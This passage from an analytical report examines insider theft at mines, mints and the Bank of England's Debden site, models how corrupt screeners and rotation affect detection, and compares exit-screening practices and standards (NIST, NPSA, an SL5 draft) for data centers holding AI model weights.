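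Lighter searches for senior staff would explain that, but so would the same search for everyone if it left out shoes, where guards reportedly found the notes. The press would need search records broken down by grade to tell which explanation is right.

Some sites exempt people from security measures by status. Kimberley's mines did not search their white employees, and Pennsylvania lets casino security and audit staff enter the count room without jumpsuits. An average search rate can hide such an exemption. Suppose a site has 950 ordinary workers and 50 managers, and each day searches half of the workers but none of the managers. Its average search rate is 47.5%, yet a manager can carry something out every day without being searched. Dishonest workers would also have reason to recruit a manager to carry things out for them.

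The reasons for exemptions are understandable. A guard may not want to search someone who can affect his career, and managers may feel that a search shows distrust. Random selection by a machine mostly solves the first problem, because the guard can say that the machine made the choice. A site that thinks its managers' time is too valuable for searches should weigh those few minutes a week against what the managers can reach.

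### Making written-off notes worthless sooner

A central bank can shorten the gap by destroying each note as soon as it has counted it. Sorting machines that count notes and shred the worn ones in a single pass are now common at central banks. There appears to be no public account of what the Bank of England changed at Debden because of the thefts, so it is unclear whether it adopted such machines in response.

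In-machine shredding also brings back a form of reconciliation. For every batch,

notes fed in = notes fit for reissue + notes shredded + notes rejected

An independent count of the batch beforehand gives the total that the fit, rejected and shredded notes should add up to. Staff can recount the fit notes and the rejects, so if the machine reports its shredded total correctly, a missing note leaves the sum short. One remaining weak point is the machine's own count, because a corrupt technician could make it report notes as shredded when it had sent them elsewhere. The other is the rejects, which the machine cannot read and people have to handle, so those notes still need two people and a short wait.

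An older idea is to deface used notes before banks send them away for destruction. The MP Gresham Cooke asked about this in the British Parliament when banks were sending used notes to London for pulping (Hansard, 1964). Millions of the notes were traveling by train each week, and he said that provincial banks could deface them with a simple machine. The chancellor, Reginald Maudling, replied only that the security of notes in transit was under continuous examination.

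Gresham Cooke was worried about train robbers, but defacing notes would also work against insiders. If staff at Debden had cut or punched every note at the last count, the cages in the vault would have held almost nothing worth stealing, even for someone with the keys. Defaced notes, unlike shredded ones, can still be counted, so an auditor could check a cage against its inventory on the day of destruction. However, defacing adds a step for every note, and a note defaced by mistake cannot go back into circulation.

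## Thefts by security staff at the Argyle mine and the Philadelphia Mint

Members of the security staff stole from the Argyle diamond mine in Western Australia and the US Mint in Philadelphia, whereas the guards who caught the official at Dewas had no reported part in the thefts there. The thieves at Argyle and Philadelphia had an insider's usual advantages, and their colleagues also expected to see them in places where another worker would have had to explain his presence.

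### Spilled diamonds at Argyle

Argyle opened in 1985 and at its peak supplied about 90% of the world's pink diamonds. Barry Crimmins, a former police officer from the state of Victoria, worked in its security department. Ord's *Pink Diamonds*, a feature for the trade magazine Jeweller, traces the thefts to an auction in April 1987, when a red diamond of less than one carat sold for US$880,000. The sale fascinated Crimmins's friend Lindsay Roddan, a Perth horse trainer, who began pressing Crimmins to steal stones. Crimmins reportedly refused several times, then changed his mind about a year later, after he noticed a gap in the mine's controls.

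Crimmins took diamonds before staff had weighed them and registered them in a computer system, when the mine did not yet have a record of individual stones. The thieves at Debden took banknotes after the last count. In both places the books balanced because the thefts happened outside the period they covered.

A rule meant to protect loose diamonds gave Crimmins the chance to steal them. Stones often fell off the conveyor belt, and staff had to call a security officer to every spillage. Crimmins told the court that he pocketed some of the spilled diamonds instead of putting them back, and admitted doing so for about a year. He also had unquestioned access to the sorting areas and knew the camera system. He took the stones to Perth in his carry-on luggage.

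The spillage rule is sensible, and Cullinan's security staff log such events too, but it depends entirely on the honesty of the officer who answers the call. If two people from different departments had attended each spillage, Crimmins would have needed an accomplice. The mine could also have weighed what each officer returned and looked for one who always returned small amounts. Someone outside the security department would have had to make that comparison.

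Accounts differ on how senior Crimmins was. JCK's *Crime Watch*, a trade report from before the trials, calls him the former security chief. Ord calls him head of security, but calls Richard Corfield, a former Scotland Yard officer, chief of security. Crimmins probably ran security at the mine itself, with Corfield above him.

Nobody has a good figure for the loss. JCK reports that up to $50 million worth of rough diamonds was stolen between 1988 and 1993. IDEX Online's *TV Probe into Argyle Pink Diamond Heist* (2025) gives at least A$50 million over at least five years, so the earlier maximum has become a minimum, apparently without new evidence. Crimmins's wife, Lynette, admitted passing about 240 rough diamonds to Roddan. If those were the only stones stolen, a $50 million loss would mean an average of more than $200,000 each, which is hard to believe of uncut diamonds when a record-breaking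 polished one had sold for US$880,000. Crimmins also handed some over himself, so either the thieves took far more than 240 stones or the $50 million figure is too high.

### A thief inside the investigation

Corfield heard in 1987 that unexplained pink diamonds were turning up in Antwerp. If Crimmins started only in 1988, as most of the account implies, those stones came from someone else or one of the dates is wrong. In 1989 Corfield visited a jeweler in Perth who said his diamonds came from Switzerland. When someone emptied the envelope of diamonds, Corfield saw Argyle dust. The mine washed its diamonds in acid on site, so the dusty stones had probably left the mine before that step. Tests matched them to Argyle, and the police opened an investigation late that year.

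The police asked Corfield for an employee in operational security whom they could trust to help, and he chose Crimmins. Corfield briefed him and named Roddan as the main suspect. Crimmins did not mention that he knew Roddan. He could now learn what the police knew and whom they were watching. The police closed the investigation before the end of 1990, but the public accounts do not establish that Crimmins's inside knowledge caused it to fail.

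A second investigation began in 1992. Prosecutors later alleged that the senior sergeant who led it had a corrupt relationship with Roddan, and they charged both men with conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. After a long preliminary hearing, the court committed them for trial, but the Crown dropped the charges before the trial, so no jury ruled on the allegation.

The thefts came to light in 1993, when Lynette Crimmins, who was in a relationship with Roddan, drunkenly broke into his house and demanded that he repay a loan. Someone called the police, and she confessed. Her husband confessed some months later. Both pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal diamonds. He received four years in prison and she received probation. Roddan pleaded not guilty to three conspiracy charges, and in 1996 a court sentenced him to six years, which it cut to three for time already served.

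In 2002 Western Australia set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, to investigate its police. The commission took 22 months (Western Australian Government, *Police Royal Commission presents its report*, 2004). The state's premier said it had exposed nearly 20 years of corruption (Western Australian Government, *Premier tables Police Royal Commission Report*, 2004). Ord reports that in the Argyle case the commission found too little evidence that corrupt officers had tried to shut down the investigation. It blamed "management failures" for letting the allegations persist for almost 13 years. The general finding about the police therefore does not prove corruption in the Argyle case.

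### Error coins at the Philadelphia Mint

William Gray joined the US Mint's police force in June 1996, after 26 years as a Philadelphia police officer, and stayed until January 2011. That September he pleaded guilty to theft of government property and tax evasion. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2011) says he stole from 2007 through 2009 and admitted receiving $2.4 million from a coin distributor in California.

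Gray took Presidential dollars that lacked their edge lettering, an error collectors prize. Ordinary $1 coins would have been a poor choice because they are heavy for their value. He removed the coins from the coining area and carried them out of the building in small bags. Coin World's *U.S. Mint clarifies ownership of error coins* (2011) reports that the distributor first paid him $20 a coin and eventually $70 to $75.

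The Mint had meant to destroy coins like these. According to the charging document, as reported in Numismatic News' *New legal standard in Mint case?*, newly struck coins went into a collection box called a trap for inspection. If inspectors found an error, staff sent the coins in the box to machines called wafflers, which crushed them for recycling. Gray, like the group at Debden, stole things that his employer had written off. A mint that allocates guards by book value would guard such rejects least, but the ones Gray stole were worth up to 75 times as much as good coins.

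Court records put the number of stolen coins at about 32,000, according to The E-Sylum's *More on the Philadelphia Mint Employee Error Coin Theft* (2011). That figure equals $2.4 million divided by $75 per coin, but the early coins sold for only $20 each, so the true number is probably higher. A Presidential dollar weighs 8.1 grams, so even 32,000 of them weigh about 260 kilograms. If Gray carried 100 coins at a time, he made 320 trips. An exit check with a 1% chance of catching him on each trip would have had a 96% chance of catching him at least once, so Gray probably faced no real exit check.

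Selling the coins was simple. Gray sent them to the distributor from a post office near his home in New Jersey and from a FedEx site, and got 50 checks in return. The E-Sylum notes that in February 2007 the Mint mistakenly released an estimated 50,000 George Washington dollars without edge lettering, so plain-edge coins were already on the market with an innocent explanation. The Mint held that collectors could keep coins it had issued by mistake, while stolen ones remained government property, but Coin World doubted that anyone could tell them apart.

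It is not publicly known how Gray was caught. The E-Sylum quotes a local newspaper's report that neither the Mint nor the US Attorney's Office would explain how the thefts had gone undiscovered for three years, and Gray would not talk either. Treasury investigators worked on the case with criminal investigators from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS's involvement is consistent with a case that began with money in a bank account, but the agency might equally have joined later because Gray had not reported the income. Banks expose some government thieves. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Leads to Arrest and Conviction of U.S. Government Employee* describes a federal accountant whose bank noticed odd deposits of Treasury checks.

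A judge sentenced Gray to three years in prison in September 2012. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Former Phila police officer sentenced in thefts of coins* (2012) reports that he also failed to pay about $801,000 in tax. The article dates his shipments from 1996 to 2011, but those are the years he was employed, and the Presidential dollars did not exist before 2007. His plea agreement required him to forfeit two houses, five vehicles and a boat, and to repay the $2.4 million at $1,000 a month, a rate at which repayment would take 200 years.

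### The allegation about Debswana's guards

The Botswana Guardian called it an "open secret" that Debswana employees, "including security officials", steal diamonds. It gave no source, name or case, so this is only an allegation. There appears to be no public court case against a Debswana guard or scanner operator. The lack of one is weak evidence of their honesty, since Debswana believed that most thefts from its mines went undetected.

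Johan Boylan's remark on the Venetia tour is stronger evidence. As De Beers's head of security systems, he had little reason to tell reporters that security employees colluded with plant workers unless it was true. But he gave no numbers and was speaking about De Beers in general. Together, the two statements are enough reason to design a check that works even if a guard is dishonest, but not enough to estimate how many Debswana guards are dishonest.

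### What one corrupt screener does to detection

When a corrupt screener is on duty, the detection probability d falls to almost zero for anyone he has agreed to let through. Suppose a site searches everyone and each honest search finds a carried item 90% of the time. If one screener in 20 is corrupt and each works alone, the average detection probability is

d = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855

That average still looks excellent, but it applies only to a thief who picks his days at random, who would soon be caught. The thief here has an accomplice who tells him which days to pick, so he carries something out on one shift in 20 and nothing on the others. He makes ten trips in about 200 shifts with almost no risk.

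A corrupt screener does less damage when a site runs two separate checks than when it runs one check in two stages. At the Royal Canadian Mint, the archway raised an alarm and a guard with a wand decided whether to dismiss it. If each stage works 90% of the time, the two together catch 81% of attempts, but one corrupt person at either stage can reduce that to zero. Suppose instead that a worker must pass two separate checks, each with its own screener and each able to stop him. If each check catches only 60% of attempts, the pair catches 84% (1 − 0.4²), because a thief has to get past both. If one screener is corrupt, the other check still catches 60%.

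A site can get part of this benefit cheaply by having the archway automatically send each alarm to someone outside the guardroom, who must also agree to close it. The guard with the wand then cannot dismiss an alarm alone.

### Random pairs and rotation

Putting two screeners at the exit protects the site as long as at least one of them is honest and willing to object. Suppose there are N screeners, k of them are corrupt, and the site draws two at random for each shift. The chance that both are corrupt is

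p = k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If 3 of 40 screeners are corrupt, a randomly assigned pair will both be corrupt on 6/1,560, or 0.38%, of shifts. Over 250 shifts, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^250, where p = 6/1,560, or about 62%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of corrupt staff and for teams of three, the size that Pennsylvania and New Jersey require for casino counts.

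| Corrupt screeners among 40 | Shifts with a fully corrupt pair | Chance of at least one in 250 shifts | Same chance with teams of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 62% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.28% | 96% | 22% |

Adding a third person helps far more than one might expect, but it requires 50% more staff. The table also shows that the protection weakens quickly as more screeners become corrupt. Going from two corrupt screeners to five multiplies the number of possible corrupt pairs by ten.

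The protection disappears if staff choose their own partners. Each of the 40 screeners works 12 or 13 of the 250 shifts a year, and two corrupt screeners can arrange to work all of theirs together. Random drawing would pair two of the three corrupt screeners only about once a year. Staff at Debden defeated the Bank's varied shifts by arranging to work together.

Rotation has a less obvious drawback. It makes at least one fully corrupt shift much more likely than if a site drew 20 pairs at random once a year and kept them. With three corrupt screeners, the chance that a yearly draw pairs two of them is only 3 in 39, or 7.7%, but that pair would then share 12 or 13 shifts. The expected number of fully corrupt shifts is the same under both systems, about 0.96 a year, and rotation makes a long run of them very unlikely.

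Whether rotating staff is better than keeping them in fixed pairs depends on how much a thief can steal in one shift. Crimmins and Gray stole in small amounts, and thieves like them need to get past screening many times, so rotation would make their thefts much harder. Someone stealing one exceptional stone needs only a single shift with corrupt staff, so rotation alone protects against this much less than its reputation suggests. Fixed pairs are still risky because partners who work together for a year have time to corrupt each other. Adding another person to the team is safer if the site can afford it.

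The draw should also come late. If the site publishes its roster a week ahead, two corrupt screeners can find out when they will work together and tell the thief. Prosecutors in a Las Vegas vault theft case said the insiders knew when only one guard would be on duty, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Insiders convicted of stealing more than $1M from Las Vegas vault*. A site could assign screeners to the exit only minutes before the shift ends. By then, a worker who has already taken something must either risk carrying it through screening or find somewhere to leave it.

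Shift swaps should be recorded, and someone outside the team should review the record. If screeners are drawn at random, any given pair among 40 should share a shift about once in three years. The chance that any of the 780 possible pairs would share five shifts in one year is less than 2%. An auditor should ask any pair that does so for the reason, though they may be friends who like working together or may share a car.

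### Vetting and searching the guards

Background checks would probably not have stopped Crimmins or Gray. Both had been police officers, a background that helps people get hired as guards, and Gray had worked at the Mint for more than ten years before he began stealing. A check at hiring can reveal an earlier conviction, but it cannot predict whether someone will steal later, when a more tempting coin is available.

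Reviewing employees' finances during employment has better evidence behind it. Gray received checks averaging $48,000, and Lawrence's transfers from Ottawa and the Debden couples' spending were also far out of line with their pay. In all three cases, a financial review would have shown that something was wrong. But an employer that reads its guards' bank statements every year intrudes on many honest people, and it will miss a thief who hoards what he steals, as the official at Dewas allegedly did. Such reviews can also detect theft only after the first sale, so they limit losses more than they prevent theft.

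Guards also have to go through the exit check. An officer's gun, handcuffs and keys would set off an archway detector every time, so the alarm would be useless unless he handed them in first. Someone else must then search him. The incoming shift can search the outgoing one, with pairs drawn at random, so that no guard searches people he has just worked with. The Mint reviewed security at all six of its facilities after Gray's arrest but does not appear to have said whether it now searches its officers.

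### Reading images again and planting test items

A scanner image has a major advantage over a pat-down because someone can look at it again. A site that already reads its images away from the booth, as De Beers does, can also have a second person at another location read a random sample of the images that the first person cleared.

Suppose a hypothetical mine rechecks one image in ten, and an honest screener finds a carried stone 90% of the time. A worker who carries a stone past a corrupt screener then has a 9% chance of being exposed on each trip and a 61% chance over ten trips. The stone may be gone by the time of the recheck, but the mine learns which worker carried it and which screener passed it. The screener can't know beforehand which images will be rechecked, so he risks his job each time he lets a stone through.

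Test items work well for identifying inattentive screeners. A site sends a staff member through the exit with a hidden item and records whether the screener finds it. Each screener needs many tests, because one who misses 10% of items will still find 30 in a row about 4% of the time.

Covert tests are much worse at finding corrupt screeners than careless ones. A bribed screener lets one particular worker through and has every reason to catch everyone else, including the tester, so he may have the best test record on the team. To catch him, the tester would have to pose as a thief and offer a bribe, which raises legal and ethical problems.

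Planting marked items works well for catching a guard who steals directly. Argyle could have marked a few diamonds and dropped them at a spillage before anyone called security. If Crimmins kept half of what he picked up, five marked stones would have had a 97% chance of exposing him. The test would have failed if Crimmins knew about it, so Argyle would have needed someone who did not report to him to run it.

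### Separate investigators and outside audits

The mistake at Argyle with the most obvious remedy was asking the security department to nominate a helper for an investigation of theft from areas its own staff guarded. Neither Corfield nor the police could know which of his officers were honest. An investigator should treat everyone with access as a possible suspect, including the most trusted, and brief as few of them as possible. A separate guard force, like the one at Dewas, avoids part of this problem.

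Independent investigators still depend on others to act on their findings. In 2021 a Denver Mint employee stole error coins that had already been through a waffling machine, which destroys them as money, according to Coin World's *Treasury OIG report offers Denver Mint theft details* (2022). The Treasury's inspector general investigated and gave the Mint its findings. Prosecutors declined the case, and the employee received a 14-day suspension, according to Coin World's *Error coinage reported stolen at Denver Mint*. The coins may have been worth very little, but a suspension is a weak deterrent to other employees.

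Outside audits work best on things that do not move. The Treasury Office of Inspector General audits the gold that the Mint holds in deep storage. Its auditors watch the Mint count the bars, have samples tested for purity and inspect the official joint seals on the compartments. If a seal is intact, nobody should have been inside since the last visit, so even a corrupt guard would have to forge a seal to hide an entry. In June 2011 the inspector general, Eric Thorson, told a congressional subcommittee that auditors had audited all of this gold and found no noteworthy exceptions. He also called its physical security "absolute" because he had seen the gold himself, which is much weaker evidence than the seals.

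Eleven weeks later Gray pleaded guilty to stealing from another part of the same agency. The two facts are compatible because gold bars in a sealed compartment have a known number and weight, while error coins are produced unpredictably and kept in a scrap box until they are destroyed. An annual audit can verify the gold, but it could check error coins only if it took place in the few hours or days before their destruction. To account for the coins, someone independent of the guards would have needed to weigh each rejected batch at the trap and again at the waffler.

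Auditors can still notice when basic equipment is missing. After a theft at a warehouse that a contractor ran for the Treasury's asset-forfeiture office, investigators found too few cameras, inadequate video retention and no badge system to record who entered the vaults. Without such records, an honest manager has little evidence of what the guards did. Debswana later spent about 350 million pula on cameras and access control, its security chief told Mining Weekly. How well that equipment works against a corrupt guard depends on whether anyone outside the security department can see the recordings and whether the guards can delete them.

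The Treasury Office of Inspector General (2021) made 18 recommendations in a later audit of the Mint's physical security. It withheld the text as too sensitive, which is reasonable for a document that lists weaknesses, so the public cannot tell whether the Mint had closed the gap that Gray used.

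## Exit screening at data centers today

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all publish descriptions of how they guard their data centers. They write mostly for customers worried about break-ins, so they describe entry at length and exit only briefly. Microsoft gives the most detail about exit. *Azure's layered approach to physical security* (2018), a company blog post, says that everyone goes through full-body metal detection before entering the server floor and again when leaving it, then through another scan to leave the building.

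In its current documentation, which is slightly less definite than the older post, Microsoft describes everyone leaving the floor as "subject to" metal detection and calls the last step a final security checkpoint. "Subject to" could mean that guards screen everyone or that they may select anyone for screening. The older post supports the first reading, and there is no sign that Microsoft has cut back. But if guards screened only half of the people leaving, the detection probability would be halved.

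Google (2024) also uses metal detectors and cameras to prevent people from taking equipment off the server floor without permission, but does not say how many people are screened. ServeTheHome, a trade site that covered Google's security layers, also mentions metal detectors for people leaving. Google rents space in other companies' data centers too, and runs its own metal detectors, cameras and biometric systems there, independent of the operator's. Google does not say whether both companies screen people on the way out, but if they do, a thief has to get past guards with two different employers, which is much harder than bribing one screener.

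Amazon's clearest statement on exit screening comes from a conference talk by Jerry Hunter, then vice president of infrastructure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which Darrow (2015) reported in *Think your data center is more secure than the cloud?* Hunter said that the doors to the server halls had metal detectors and that nothing could go in or out "without setting off an alarm". If that were literally true, every technician carrying a screwdriver would set off an alarm, so the alarms would tell guards little. AWS's current page on the rooms that hold customer data, *Data Layer*, describes door alarms, cameras and multi-factor entry but does not mention metal detectors or exit searches. AWS may well still use them, since a page for customers need not list every control, but a remark from 2015 is weak evidence of its practice in 2026.

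### One technician's visit

A technician who needs to replace a failed drive at a Microsoft data center must first request access. Microsoft grants it only for a stated business reason, for a limited time and for the part of the site where the work is. These limits keep out people who have no work there, but they don't keep out an insider whose job gives him a good reason to be in the room. At the building entrance, the technician passes security officers and proves his identity with two factors, one of them biometric.

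The next check is a metal detector at the entrance to the server floor, where Microsoft allows only approved devices. Like the Venetia mine's ban on coins, this rule limits the legitimate metal people carry through screening, but less completely. Unlike a mine worker, who can start a shift with empty pockets, a technician needs tools, a replacement drive and perhaps a laptop, so he still has metal on him when he leaves. Microsoft doesn't publish how screeners deal with it. They could inspect his tools separately or have him leave them on the server floor. An approved laptop is harder to screen because a metal detector can't detect data, so someone has to check what the laptop holds by other means.

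Cameras cover the front and back of the racks. Microsoft says that staff always monitor the video and that a supervisor is always in the control room. But a hall with 500 racks has 1,000 rack faces, and nobody can watch them all closely. When a door alarm goes off, the system shows the supervisor live video of that door. This helps with intruders, but an authorized technician would presumably not set off a door alarm.

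Even closely watching a technician remove a drive would reveal little about whether he is stealing it, because removing drives is his job. Any theft happens when the drive goes somewhere other than the place for failed drives. To notice that, someone has to follow the drive from camera to camera or scan it at each handover.

He then leaves the floor through the second metal detection. As at the Mint, the detection probability depends on the chance a that the detector reacts and the chance r that a secondary search then finds the item, multiplied here by the share s of leavers whom the site screens:

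d = s × a × r

Microsoft has published some information about s but none about a or r. Its description would be accurate for a site where s = 1, a = 0.95 and r = 0.8, where the check catches 76% of attempts, and also for a site where s = 1, a = 0.5 and r = 0.05, where it catches 2.5%.

The value of a depends largely on the detector's setting. A more sensitive setting lets less through but produces more alarms from belts and boots, and guards who clear harmless alarms all day may stop taking them seriously. The value of r depends on what guards do after an alarm, which is where the Royal Canadian Mint's check failed.

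The technician's last check is at the building exit. The more it resembles the check before it, the less it adds. Suppose each check catches 70% of attempts. If they miss attempts independently of each other, 9% get past both. If both use the same kind of detector at the same setting, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed, and nearly 30% will get through. Microsoft called this step a "scan" in 2018 and does not explain what it involves now.

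Records could make up for some of this. Microsoft's security staff write a report after each security event, investigate the cause and record what they changed. It is unclear whether an exit alarm counts as an event if the search finds nothing. The searches after all 28 of Lawrence's alarms at the Mint found nothing, so a system that kept only confirmed incidents would have had no record of him. Microsoft also logs each entry and exit and analyzes the log for anomalies. If detector alarms go into the same log, the analysis could identify a person who sets off far too many.

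Microsoft keeps surveillance recordings for at least 90 days, unless local law requires otherwise. That period would have covered all 78 days of Lawrence's alarms if someone had checked the recordings by mid-March 2015. It would have covered very little of the thefts at Argyle or Debden, which went on for years.

The table compares what the three companies' documents establish. "Not described" means only that these documents leave the matter out.

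| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detection on leaving the server floor | Yes, apparently for everyone | Yes, share of people not described | Claimed in 2015, absent from the current page |
| Further check at the building exit | Yes, method not described | Not described | Not described |
| Detector settings | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Secondary search after an alarm | Not described | Not described | Not described |
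| Alarm counts by person | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Results of tests with planted items | Not described | Not described | Not described |

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this. A thief could use published detector settings and search procedures to work out what he could carry and where guards do not look, so the empty rows are not evidence that the companies lack these things. An operator could, however, publish the share of planted drives that its screeners found last year without revealing how they found them, and outside auditors could check the figure. AWS says that external auditors examine it against more than 2,600 requirements and may watch camera feeds, interview staff and inspect access-control devices. It does not mention anyone testing the screening by trying to carry a drive out.

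### Encryption and the destruction room

A technician who got a drive out of a Google data center probably could not read it. Google encrypts stored data, and according to its security overview, a thief who took a storage device could not decrypt it without the keys. This is a major difference from a mine or a mint, though encryption does not remove the motive to steal drives or memory, because the hardware keeps its resale value. Someone who wants model weights needs either the drive and its keys, or access to a system that has already decrypted the weights and a device to copy them onto.

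Google also plans for an attacker who has permission to be on the data center floor. It removes or disables exposed ports on its machines and locks the rest through firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. Its storage media send a signal if someone tampers with them. Google also encloses some racks behind locked doors with alarms. If a rack door opens and then a machine's case opens, the system may treat this as an attack, shut down sensitive services, wipe their data and disconnect the rack from the network.

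Google's conclusion that even an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data" seems too strong. Technicians open racks and cases whenever they repair something, so the system has to distinguish a repair from a theft. Google lists task-based access control among its protections, which presumably means that a rack opens only for someone with an assigned job there, but a dishonest technician may have that job. The controls still reduce what he can do. Unlike an exit check, they act before any data has reached a device he could carry, and they don't depend on a guard at a door.

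Retired drives leave by a separate route. Wong (2020), in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, describes how Google labels every drive and scans the label from installation until the drive leaves service. A drive that fails a performance test comes off the inventory and goes to a restricted room, where staff overwrite it with zeros. If they cannot erase it, they store it securely until they can destroy it.

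This leaves a gap between inventory and destruction, as at Debden, but Google can detect a missing drive much more easily because each drive has its own label. Staff can compare the list of drives that left service with the list of those erased or shredded.

The comparison is reliable only if the second list is accurate, and a corrupt employee could record a drive as shredded and keep it. Google requires two independent verifications before an erased drive may leave its custody, and it shreds on site any drive that fails. ServeTheHome describes a locker with a door on each side, through which floor staff pass drives to the destruction room. Only authorized people in that room can take them out. The locker also separates the people who remove drives from the people who destroy them, as a banknote press should separate those who reject notes from those who shred them.

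NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's main catalog of security controls, includes an optional rule that two technically qualified people erase storage media together. The rule is partly meant to guard against "false claims" of erasure.

Amazon's public position on old drives has become less absolute. Hunter said in 2015 that a disk could leave only as "confetti" and that Amazon did not return broken disks under warranty. AWS now says that media which held customer data stay under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. This wording would allow an erased drive to leave intact. A rule that every drive must be shredded makes exit screening easier, because a screener who finds a whole drive knows that something is wrong. A site that releases erased drives has to check the paperwork for each one.

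### The NIST control on exit checks

NIST's catalog has one entry, PE-3(2), that deals directly with people carrying things out. It calls for organizations to "perform security checks" at the perimeter of the facility or system for "exfiltration of information or removal of system components", at a frequency they choose.

The wording covers information as well as hardware. A metal detector can help find a drive that someone took from a rack, but it cannot detect whether an approved device holds more data leaving than it did entering.

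PE-3(2) is also an enhancement, an optional addition to a basic control. The basic control, PE-3, requires organizations to control who enters and leaves, using guards or devices such as card readers, and to keep access logs. It does not require anyone to check what people are carrying. An organization normally adopts an enhancement because it is part of a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for systems of a given sensitivity, or because the organization chooses to add it.

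FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for the US government, does not appear to include PE-3(2) in any of its baselines. It lists the preceding enhancement, PE-3(1), in one baseline but shows none for PE-3(2). A cloud company could therefore probably win federal approval without searching anyone on exit. Microsoft's metal detectors seem to go beyond what FedRAMP requires.

NIST's advice on monitoring has similar gaps by the standards of a mine or a mint. It requires organizations to review access logs, and its examples of suspicious behavior include visits outside normal hours and repeated visits to areas where a person does not usually go, but not repeated alarms at an exit. Video surveillance is an optional enhancement. An organization that adopts it must review the recordings at intervals it sets, but does not have to watch the cameras live. Thieves in casino count rooms have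 gone undetected for a long time under those conditions.

Another useful optional enhancement in NIST's catalog is correlating computer audit records with physical monitoring. An analyst could then notice, for example, that the same technician set off the exit detector on three days when a drive had gone offline in his area. The Royal Canadian Mint never made this kind of comparison between its alarm log and its work rosters.

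The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from a US think tank, concludes that the usual standards work for the data centers they were written for, but that nobody designed them for sites that train frontier AI models. Operators have to treat such a site like any other data center or invent their own controls. The analysis draws attention to checkpoints, which are copies of a model that the operator saves during training to recover from a crash. These copies are portable, so a site may hold many copies worth stealing in storage that staff think of as backup.

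As a stopgap, the think tank recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and adding what AI sites need. If FedRAMP's list is a good guide, that baseline would not include PE-3(2), so an operator would have to add exit checks itself. Among physical gaps, the summary instead emphasizes the electronic signals that equipment gives off, which a spy could pick up from outside.

### British advice on devices and searches

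The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) gives more attention to what people carry. Its *Data hall risks for owners* treats any equipment that can store, record or transmit data as a risk when someone brings it into a data center. It suggests having people hand in their phones before they enter sensitive areas, with lockers and signs at the door to make the rule easier to follow. It also suggests keeping a register of authorized devices and controlling their entry and exit.

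A register of devices would partly solve the problem that technicians have legitimate reasons to carry metal. If it lists each device's serial number, the screener can check that the laptop going out is the one that came in. A drive that is not on the register needs an explanation. This is reconciliation applied to devices, and it works better than reconciliation of data because a device, unlike data, cannot be in two places at once. It still does not show what the technician copied onto the laptop while inside.

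NPSA also asks operators whether they could put building equipment such as cooling plant outside the data hall, so that fewer technicians need to go in. Much as with automated diamond recovery, guards then have fewer people to search and more time for each one.

The most direct mention of searches is in advice for tenants. *The data hall*, from NPSA's predecessor, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), tells customers who rent a whole hall or suite that they are usually responsible for its security, which it describes as a second perimeter inside the operator's own. In a shared hall, it says, a customer can cage its racks, may want to introduce "a search and screening process" for the area it controls, and should put tamper-evident seals on secure racks and cables.

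An AI developer that rents its computing capacity would be in this position. The operator's guards control the building exit, but they may not know which drives hold model weights or which of the tenant's staff are supposed to carry one. If the tenant doesn't run its own checks, each company can easily assume the other is searching people. Google avoids this in rented space by bringing its own detectors.

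None of this is compulsory. Both documents list things to consider, and neither gives a number for how many people to search or how good the search should be.

### The SL5 draft

The strictest published proposal for AI sites is a March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It aims for Security Level 5 (SL5), which is meant to withstand the most capable state-backed attackers. The name comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The draft limits how fast data can leave over the network and also sets rules for the doors and the people inside.

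The draft requires every entry and exit point of a protected area to have a vestibule, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. Together with sensors and identity checks, the vestibule stops one person from slipping through behind another or using a colleague's credentials. Google has a similar device, a tubular doorway that admits one person at a time and scans their eyes. Neither device checks what the person is carrying. The draft does not require a scan for carried items, although a vestibule would be a convenient place for one because it already holds each person alone for a few seconds.

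The draft requires two authorized people to be present inside the protected area at all times. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including a vendor's repair technician, must be accompanied by one of those staff throughout, and the site must log everything they do. The draft also requires dual authorization for sensitive operations on the weights, and suggests enforcing it with cryptography that splits a secret between two people so that neither can act alone. Splitting the secret is stronger than a signature on a form or Debden's two locks, because nobody can get around it by changing a padlock.

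The draft repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating dual-authorization duties, but that advice applies to approving commands. The rule that two people must be present in the room comes from a different control, and the draft does not mention rotation for it, so a site could comply with the same two people working together every day.

Rotation also works less well when few people hold the clearance. If 2 people among 40 are corrupt, a random draw pairs them on 0.13% of shifts, but if there are 2 among 8, it pairs them on 3.6%, or about nine shifts in a year of 250. Strict vetting should make corrupt people rarer, but a site that clears only a handful of staff depends almost entirely on the vetting being right. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

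The draft's physical controls include no search of people or their belongings on the way out. The first version concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as special construction and new chip designs. Exit screening can wait for a later version because an operator can buy an archway detector and train guards in months, so its absence probably doesn't mean that Thiergart and colleagues think searches are unnecessary.

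Thiergart and colleagues also describe the draft as a partial overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalog that leaves the underlying requirements in force. The overlay doesn't automatically apply NIST's exit check, PE-3(2), because that check is an optional enhancement and an overlay keeps only the controls that an organization has already adopted. The full version will build on several government baselines, including FedRAMP's highest, which apparently would not add PE-3(2). Another baseline might, as might the parts that the draft borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. The draft uses only a subset of that standard, so any search rules in it would apply only if the site's subset included them. An operator that wants exit searches at an SL5 site should write them in explicitly.

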